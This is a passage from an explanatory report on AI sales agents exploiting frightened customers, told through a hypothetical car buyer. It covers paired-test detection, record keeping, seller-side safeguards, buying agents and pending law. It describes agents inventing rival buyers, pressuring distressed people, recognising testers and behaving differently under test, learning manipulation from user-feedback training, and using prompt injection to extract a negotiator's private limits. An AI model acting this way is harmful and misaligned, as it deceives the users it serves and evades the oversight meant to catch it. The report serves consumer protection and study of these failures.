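Mentioning Monday would test the effect of a deadline, not of fear. To separate the two effects, the investigator needs four kinds of customer: one who only has a deadline, one who only sounds afraid, one with both and one with neither.

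The number of chats depends on how much prices vary for other reasons. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the prices, and *δ* is the smallest gap worth detecting. The two *z* values set the risk of error. At 5% significance, the test finds a gap in one out of 20 cases where none exists, so the first *z* is 1.96. At 80% power, it detects a real gap of size *δ* four times out of five, so the second *z* is 0.84.

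If prices have a standard deviation of 400 euros and the investigator wants to detect a gap of 100 euros:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 400^2}{100^2} \approx 251$$

That is about 500 conversations in total, far too many for Maya, but a consumer association could manage them with software that sends the messages. Detecting a gap half as large, 50 euros, would take four times as many conversations.

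The dealer in the earlier pricing example would be much easier to catch. It withheld a 600-euro discount from 80% of pressed buyers and 20% of calm ones, so pressed buyers paid 360 euros more on average. With the same spread of prices, about 20 conversations per group would be enough to show the gap, if the testers' messages triggered the detector as often as real buyers' messages did.

Matching the enquiries also reduces the number needed if the two prices in a pair rise and fall together, for example because the dealer changes its prices every day. The investigator can then analyse the differences within pairs. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two prices, about 126 matched pairs would be enough, instead of 251 unmatched pairs.

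An agent that exploits few people is much harder to detect. If it withheld the 600 euros from only one distressed customer in 50 and from no calm ones, the average gap would be 12 euros, and the test would need more than 17,000 conversations per group. The investigator would do better to find out how those customers differ from the others and write enquiries that resemble theirs.

### What can defeat the test

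The agent may detect that it is being tested. Hundreds of new customers who ask about the same car, follow a similar script and never buy anything would stand out, and the software could learn to give them all the discount. Volkswagen's engine software similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators can vary the wording, spread the chats over several weeks and complete some purchases. They can also ask real customers to donate their chats, but these customers differ in other ways besides how frightened they are, which makes the effect of fear harder to isolate.

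Daily price changes matter less if testers send the paired enquiries close together and in random order. A test that sent all the calm enquiries on Monday and all the frightened ones on Friday would be nearly useless, because prices could have changed in between.

The dealer may also have a legitimate reason for the gap. Getting a car ready by Monday might mean paying a mechanic overtime, or the discount might be for customers who can wait until a quiet week. The investigator can check this by having the calm customer ask for Monday collection too. If the gap disappears, the dealer is charging for speed; otherwise, the dealer needs another explanation.

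The test could also understate the disadvantage frightened customers face. They may be less likely to ask for a discount, and a script that makes everyone ask could hide that difference. Honest dealers can also fail the test by chance. If a regulator tests 20 of them at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail, so the regulator should repeat the test on any dealer that fails before accusing it.

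Even a clear result shows only an average effect. It can support an order to stop the practice, but it doesn't show that Maya was one of the customers who paid more. She needs the dealer's records to show that.

### What the records would add

A useful log would contain the whole chat, any emotion score, the offers the agent was allowed to make and the one it chose, as well as the model version, instructions and price list in force at the time. If the log includes the scores and rules, an investigator may be able to see at once that the agent labelled Maya "urgent" and removed her discount.

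If no rule exists, the investigator could replay Maya's chat up to the price quote. She would run it through the same version of the agent 200 times as Maya wrote it and 200 times without the sentence about Monday. If the agent offered the discount in 20 of the original runs and 170 of the edited ones, the sentence almost certainly made it less likely to offer the discount. This is close to the comparison that the definition of exploitation requires, and unlike a paired test, it uses Maya's own words. It works less well later in the chat, because Maya would have replied differently to a different offer.

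Replaying requires the old software, but a vendor that updates its agent every week may not keep earlier versions, and the developer may have retired the underlying model. The clinic in the Hamm case switched off its chatbot and changed it straight after the first complaint. That was right for its customers, but it means investigators should ask a company to preserve the old version before telling it what they have found.

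Training records help to show what the company could have expected. If the vendor rewarded profit alone and never tested how the agent treated anxious customers, the company would find it harder to claim that the result was a surprise. Examples that taught the agent to respect limits, like those in Javo's training, would count in the company's favour. So would a record that the vendor had found the problem and fixed it, though that record would also prove that the vendor had known about it.

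### Who can demand them

A 2017 EU regulation on consumer protection cooperation lets national authorities investigating cross-border infringements demand relevant documents and data in any format. They can also inspect a company's premises and make test purchases under a cover identity, which helps if an agent can recognise testers who never buy. In Britain, the CMA can require information by written notice and fine companies that don't comply. In the US, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. In 2024 it used a related power to order eight companies to explain their tools for setting individual prices from personal data.

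Under the enforcement rules proposed with the DFA, the European Commission could investigate companies as well as fine them. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the UCPD with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Companies from outside the EU would also have to appoint a legal representative to cooperate with authorities, according to Xinhua. This would help if the dealer were in Lyon but the vendor holding all the scores and training records were in California.

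All these powers depend on somebody having kept the records. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies will generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. But these duties have been postponed, and a dealer can avoid them by using an agent that only reads text. Unless another rule requires the dealer to keep the scores and old versions, it may have deleted them before anyone asks for them.

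## Safeguards in the seller's agent and on the buyer's side

Even good records help Maya only after she has paid. A dealer could instead build its agent so that her fear can't change her offer, and Maya could send software to bargain for her. The dealer can choose from five main safeguards, but no single one would have changed all three versions.

| Safeguard in the dealer's software | A: withheld discount | B: invented rival | C: repeated warnings |
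|---|---|---|---|
| A separate pricing program that never sees the chat | Stops it, unless her deadline reaches the program another way | No effect | No effect on the pressure |
| Emotion readings for customer service only | Stops a rule based on her mood, but not one based on her deadline | The agent can still lie, but can't use a reading to pick whom to lie to | Helps if a reading of fear triggered the warnings |
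| A pause when the customer seems distressed | No effect, because the price is the same tomorrow | Gives her time to doubt the story | Stops it if the pause covers the warranty |
| Training on returns and complaints | Little effect, because she never learns of the discount | Little effect, because she may feel lucky | Helps if customers like her cancel |
| A check on each message before it goes out | No effect | Stops it if the check can look up appointments | Stops it if the check covers the whole chat |

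### Keeping the chat away from the price

To prevent Version A, a dealer can have a language model talk to Maya and a separate program set the price. The program receives a short list of facts, such as which car she wants and which promotions are running, and returns an offer that the language model can't change. Zowie's debt-collection agent already works this way and only relays offers from a separate engine. But this design protects Maya only if the list leaves out her mood, and a dealer could add an entry such as "urgent".

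If *x* stands for the listed facts and *m* for Maya's messages, the aim is:

$$P(\text{price} \mid x, m) = P(\text{price} \mid x)$$

Anyone who knows the listed facts learns nothing more about her price from her chat. The dealer can guarantee this by never connecting the pricing program to the chat. An inspector can check it by reading the list and confirming the program has no other inputs, which is much less work than a paired test with hundreds of conversations.

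Some of the listed facts can still reveal urgency, such as the collection date, which the program may need. Suppose 80% of pressed buyers want the car within three days and only 20% of calm buyers do. The date then identifies pressed buyers as accurately as the detector in the earlier pricing example did. A dealer that withheld the discount from early collections would make the same 960 euros per enquiry without reading anybody's emotions. The remedy is to let the date change the price only by the amount it adds to the dealer's costs. If getting the car ready by Monday takes 80 euros of overtime, Maya pays 80 euros more instead of 600.

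The language model can also pass on her urgency through its choices. If the pricing program gives a discount only on request, the model may request one for calm buyers but not for her. The program can prevent this by sending its best offer every time. It is harder to stop the model from showing worried customers more expensive cars, because choosing suitable cars is its job.

No published trial appears to measure whether anxious customers pay less under this design. The argument for it is that software can't use information it never receives. Withholding information works well for Maya's mood but poorly for her deadline.

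### Handovers and pauses

A dealer can also keep the emotion readings but limit how they are used. If the system reads a customer as anxious, it might call in a member of staff or move cars that are ready to drive away to the top of the list. The programs that set prices and choose sales pitches would never receive the reading.

But handing a consumer over to a person doesn't always relieve the pressure. A salesperson on commission who receives a chat marked "anxious" can exploit that anxiety just as the agent could. In the study by Choi and colleagues, human callers collected more money from debtors than AI callers did, so a lender that passes its most distressed debtors to people may increase the pressure on those debtors. The handover is safer if the employee's pay doesn't depend on the sale.

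Pauses suit Version C best. The agent could sell Maya the car tonight and offer the warranty in a single message the next day. The pause shouldn't cover the car, which she needs by Monday. It also fails if the agent keeps texting her about gearboxes overnight.

The software will often pause sales to calm customers, since a classifier like the hypothetical one from earlier can flag more calm customers than worried ones. These errors do less damage than they do in pricing. A calm customer loses almost nothing by waiting a day for a warranty, but may leave without a car after getting an inflated quote. So a detector can be good enough for triggering pauses even if using it to set prices would be indefensible.

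### Rewarding sales that last

An agent that learns from closed sales gets the same credit whether a buyer cancels a warranty the next morning or keeps it for years. A dealer can change this by waiting to count the sale until the buyer has had time to cancel.

Suppose a gentle pitch sells the warranty to 20 of every 100 customers, and one of those buyers cancels within 14 days. A hard pitch sells it to 30, and 12 cancel. If training rewards closed sales, the hard pitch scores higher, 30 to 20, and the agent becomes pushier. The gentle pitch scores higher, 19 to 18, if training counts only sales that aren't cancelled within the 14 days.

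The result depends on customers cancelling. If only 5 of the 30 did, the hard pitch would win again, by 25 to 19. Many people keep what they have bought because they never get round to returning it, and in places without a right to cancel, the agent may have hardly any returns to learn from. It also has to wait weeks for each result, which slows its training.

Customer ratings arrive sooner, but they are a poor substitute. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. People whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices, yet they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. The averages were 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Maya would probably give the dealer in Version A a good rating too. Rewarding approval can even make things worse. The small model in *On Targeted Manipulation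 and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* learned its harmful behaviour while training to please users. Returns and complaints are harder for an agent to reduce with charm, though it might still learn to talk people out of complaining.

### Checking messages before they go out

A second program can read each message that the agent drafts and block the bad ones. To catch Version B, it also needs access to the dealer's appointment book. "Another buyer is coming at five" is acceptable if it is true, so the program has to look for the appointment and block the claim if there isn't one.

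Each message in Version C would pass if the program checked it separately, so the check needs to keep count across messages. Once Maya has refused the warranty, the check could block any further message that brings up breakdowns unless she asks about them.

Such checks can miss hints, such as "I can't promise it will still be here tomorrow." That is true of every car on the lot, but it may frighten Maya almost as much as the invented rival does. On a phone call, the check also has to finish before the customer notices a pause.

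The low rate of banned tactics in the Javo trial is encouraging, but the auditors had no unfiltered agent to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much the filters contributed.

### Whether an agent must notice distress to avoid exploiting it

The main difficulty with safeguards that depend on emotion inference is that an agent must be able to tell that Maya is frightened to slow down for her, and it can use that same ability to exploit her.

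It is only partly possible to hide the buyer's mood from the agent. A filter could rewrite her message before the sales model sees it, so that "I have to be at work on Monday and can't go through this again" becomes "needs a car by Monday". This removes her fear but leaves the deadline. No filter can remove that too without making the agent useless to her, because it might then offer her a car that arrives on Thursday.

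However, several protections don't require the agent to notice anything:

- It gives every customer the same discount on the same car.
- It mentions another buyer only if one is in the appointment book.
- It drops an optional extra after one refusal, whoever refuses.

Together, these rules would have changed all three versions. They are also easier to check than a promise to treat worried people gently. Detection is needed only for extra help, such as pauses and handovers.

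The rules have drawbacks. Some calm customers would have welcomed a second chance to buy the warranty. A single price can also be high. If four in five buyers are pressed, the dealer in the earlier example would charge everyone 11,400 euros. A dealer that profits from Version A has no commercial reason to adopt the first rule unless a law or its software supplier requires it.

### What model developers forbid

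Suppliers of the underlying language models have their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

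The order of authority is less helpful to Maya than these values sound. OpenAI sets limits on the model, the business that builds on it can direct it within those limits, and the user can direct it within the limits set by both. In a dealer's chat, the dealer is the business and Maya is the user, so faithfulness to human intent largely means faithfulness to the dealer's intent.

Inventing a rival buyer, as in Version B, conflicts with honesty even if the dealer wants it. Repeating true warnings to a frightened customer arguably conflicts with supporting her agency. But quoting a price that the dealer chose, as in Version A, probably conflicts with no principle. An earlier version of the Spec, reposted on CSDN, barred using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but withholding a discount hardly counts as that kind of manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its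 Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases, and Versions A and C are hard cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific. Even if a business instructs it to, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. This rule covers Version B and, depending on the details, Version C. Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bans fraud and deception. Google DeepMind has also listed harmful manipulation among the severe risks of advanced models since September 2025, but it means systematic changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which would not include selling someone an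 overpriced warranty.

Models don't always follow such rules. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and found dark patterns in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% to 61% by model. This rate is far higher than the 0.01% in the Javo audit largely because the two studies counted different things. *DarkBench* used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, had other language models grade the answers, and counted patterns such as favouring the developer's own brand and claiming human-like feelings. The Javo auditors looked for sales pressure in ordinary chats. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent would exploit a frightened car buyer.

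A seller's instructions can also make an agent act against its developer's good intentions. For example, Salvi and colleagues had a chat agent covertly promote sponsored e-books.

### A buying agent that doesn't sound worried

Maya could tell her own buying agent what she needs and have it write to the dealer. The dealer's agent would then see only the buying agent's messages, which wouldn't show her shaky typing or mention the last breakdown.

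Her agent can also hide her deadline by asking when the car would be ready instead of saying that she needs it by Monday. If the answer is Saturday, the agent knows the car will be ready in time and has revealed very little. This would prevent Version A, as long as her agent keeps private information to itself, unlike many of the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

In Project Deal, an employee named Rowan told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one of the simulated markets, the agent said it was looking for a bike and had up to $100 to spend. It added that a bike would turn everything around for "this poor, tired cowboy". The seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65. In another run, where the seller's agent used a weaker model, Rowan's agent bought the same broken folding bike for $38. Revealing his spending limit and despair may not have cost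 Rowan anything, but Maya needs a buying agent that keeps such things private.

The second advantage is that she can set a limit while she is calm, and her agent won't raise it at midnight out of fear. Suppose her reservation price is 11,400 euros and the dealer would otherwise hold out for 11,300. Buying at that price would leave her only 100 euros better off than walking away. If she tells her agent to stop at 10,800 and the dealer accepts, she is 600 euros better off. If the dealer refuses, she gains nothing. The limit is therefore worth setting if the chance that the dealer accepts is better than one in six, though a cautious person would want better odds before risking the loss of the car.

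Her agent can improve those odds by contacting other dealers at the same time. If one dealer in three would sell her this model for 10,800 euros, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one by asking five. This probably helps more than hiding her fear does, because it improves the poor alternatives that made her easy to overcharge.

In Version B, a buyer's agent that has four other quotes can pass up the car despite the made-up rival buyer. In Version C, the agent can refuse the warranty every time it is offered, without getting tired, and then show Maya the price and terms in the morning.

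But an agent that reports back to Maya can pass the seller's pressure on to her. If it tells her, "The seller says somebody else is coming at five. Shall I go to 11,400?", she faces the same pressure as in Version B. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should push for its client while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The questions include how often the agent should check in during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea was for the user to sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Maya could put her limit in such a document. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

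Having agents check in less often also has drawbacks. The agents in Project Deal never consulted their owners once trading began, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### When the other side has the better agent

Anthropic's published experiments provide more evidence about unequal agents than about negotiation rules. In Project Deal, 69 employees each got a $100 budget, and Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted their agents to buy and sell. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

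For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the buyer saved roughly 12%. The percentage may not be the same for cars as for ping-pong balls, but 12% of a car's price would be a lot of money.

People barely noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 preferred those from the Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. So if Maya's agent bargained badly, she probably couldn't tell, and bad reviews might not drive weak agents out of the market.

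Telling a weak agent to be tough doesn't seem to solve the problem. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices in Project Deal. In a follow-up in September 2026, 201 employees traded books through agents, half with instructions to be ruthless and half with instructions to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless instructions improved the result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving from Haiku to Opus improved it by six times as much. Some of the cooperative agents accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Maya might not want her agent to make similar concessions to a car dealer.

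Maya's agent also has to understand her. In the book experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents talked with their owners for about five minutes and then ranked ten books on their behalf. They agreed with the owner on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what agents didn't know about people, and less because of how they traded. A car buyer can state a budget and a date more easily than a taste in novels, so Maya's agent might do better.

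Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones, according to Colliander, so Maya could not judge whether her price is good from the friendly tone of the dealer's agent. One agent tried to get private information out of its opponent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to make another AI model obey them. Such an attack could reveal Maya's limit even if her agent would not otherwise disclose it.

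The law offers little protection against such attacks. Christoph Busch's July 2026 paper for CERRE, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. EU law also leaves it unclear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Busch warns that an agent run by a merchant has an incentive to steer people towards that merchant's products. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would partly address this, because Maya would learn that the dealer was paying her agent.

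### Whether a seller can shut the agent out

A buying agent can't help a consumer if the seller refuses to deal with it. The main American case on this so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet web browser, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't authorise this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

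Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whether or not customers had given theirs.

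The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that customers, not Perplexity, probably "access" Amazon's computers through the Assistant.

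That conclusion relied on how the software works. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that logged in from its maker's servers. The court also thought an injunction would hold back a new technology, but it limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rules for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network.

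The decision means a dealer would have trouble treating an agent in Maya's own browser as a hacker. It doesn't oblige the dealer to answer that agent or offer it a discount, and the dealer can still try to block it by technical means. A dealer could also reserve its best prices for customers who do the chatting themselves, so that its own agent can read their emotions.

*Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) includes an interview with Zach Shefska, chief executive of CarEdge. Shefska argues that a dealer who gives written prices to human shoppers should need a compelling operational or security reason to refuse them to an authorised agent, but accepts that dealers may check whether the agent really represents a customer. CarEdge sells negotiation tools to car buyers and is building connections that let agents read dealers' stock and prices, so it would profit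 if this view were widely accepted. Shefska expects agents to identify themselves openly, and says Sierra and Meta have announced a common protocol for this. Identification would help honest dealers answer quickly, but it would also let dishonest dealers quote agents a different price.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give buying agents a right to access some websites. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was then before the Senate Commerce Committee.

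Under the June draft, Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, proposed that users of large online platforms could appoint an agent to act for them on the same terms as they could act themselves. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. In return for access, the agent would owe the user several duties:

- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions.
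- It may not use the user's data for advertising or behavioural profiling.
- It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request.

Users could not waive these duties, even by agreeing to terms of service. An agent would break the first duty if it took a secret commission from Maya's dealer for a bad deal, or if it went over her limit.

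A provider whose agents had collected thousands of quotes could compare the records and notice that one dealer charged more to people with deadlines, which Maya can't discover from her own purchase. It is unclear whether the draft's limits on using people's data would allow this comparison.

The right of access covers only platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers. Maya's dealer is far too small, so it could keep ignoring her agent, although a very large car marketplace might qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't cover agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if a seller tricks the agent with prompt injection. The firm expects sellers to start trying to persuade agents instead of people.

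The bill would place no duties on the dealer's sales agent, which could still do everything in Versions A, B and C to a customer who came alone.

### The case for third-party helpers

Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* gives the fullest argument for protecting people this way. American consumer law dates from the 1930s and mostly regulates how businesses treat customers. Laws of the same period went further for workers and investors by strengthening the unions and stockbrokers that act for them. Consumer law did not do the same because consumers had hardly any such agents at the time, even for buying a house.

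Van Loo argues that regulators can't keep up by banning one tactic at a time, since there are countless ways to make people pay more. An AI agent that visits every shop and compares final prices could protect people from many of these tactics at once. It could do this even for savings of a few dollars, which would never justify hiring a human. The law would need to remove the legal and technical barriers that businesses put in the way of these agents and make sure the agents are loyal to their users, perhaps through a fiduciary duty.

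Safeguards matter both in the seller's agent and on the buyer's side. A dominant company can easily remove a tool that helps users. Block Party, an app that helped Twitter users block harassers in bulk, closed after Twitter withdrew its free access. People may also trust an agent too much or, as apparently happened in Project Deal, be unable to judge its work.

This approach suits Version A particularly well. Courts and regulators struggle to explain what is unlawful about withholding a discount, but a buying agent can look for a better price without anyone having to prove that the seller broke the law. Van Loo also discusses the objections that such a system relies heavily on private companies and that evidence of its success is limited.

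Buying agents can also create a problem for customers who don't have one. In the earlier pricing example, a dealer without a detector charged everybody 10,800 euros to keep the calm half of its customers. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 30 of the 50 calm ones start using buying agents and shop elsewhere. Only 10 of the 50 pressed customers do the same, because the others have no time to set up an agent. The dealer's chat is left with 40 pressed customers and 20 calm ones.

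At a price of 10,800 euros, the dealer still earns 800 euros per enquiry. At 11,400 euros, only the two thirds of customers who are pressed buy, but the dealer earns an average of 933 euros per enquiry. It therefore raises the price for everyone left in the chat, without inferring anyone's emotions. If phones came with a loyal buying agent already set up, pressed customers could leave as easily as calm ones, and the dealer would have less reason to raise the price.
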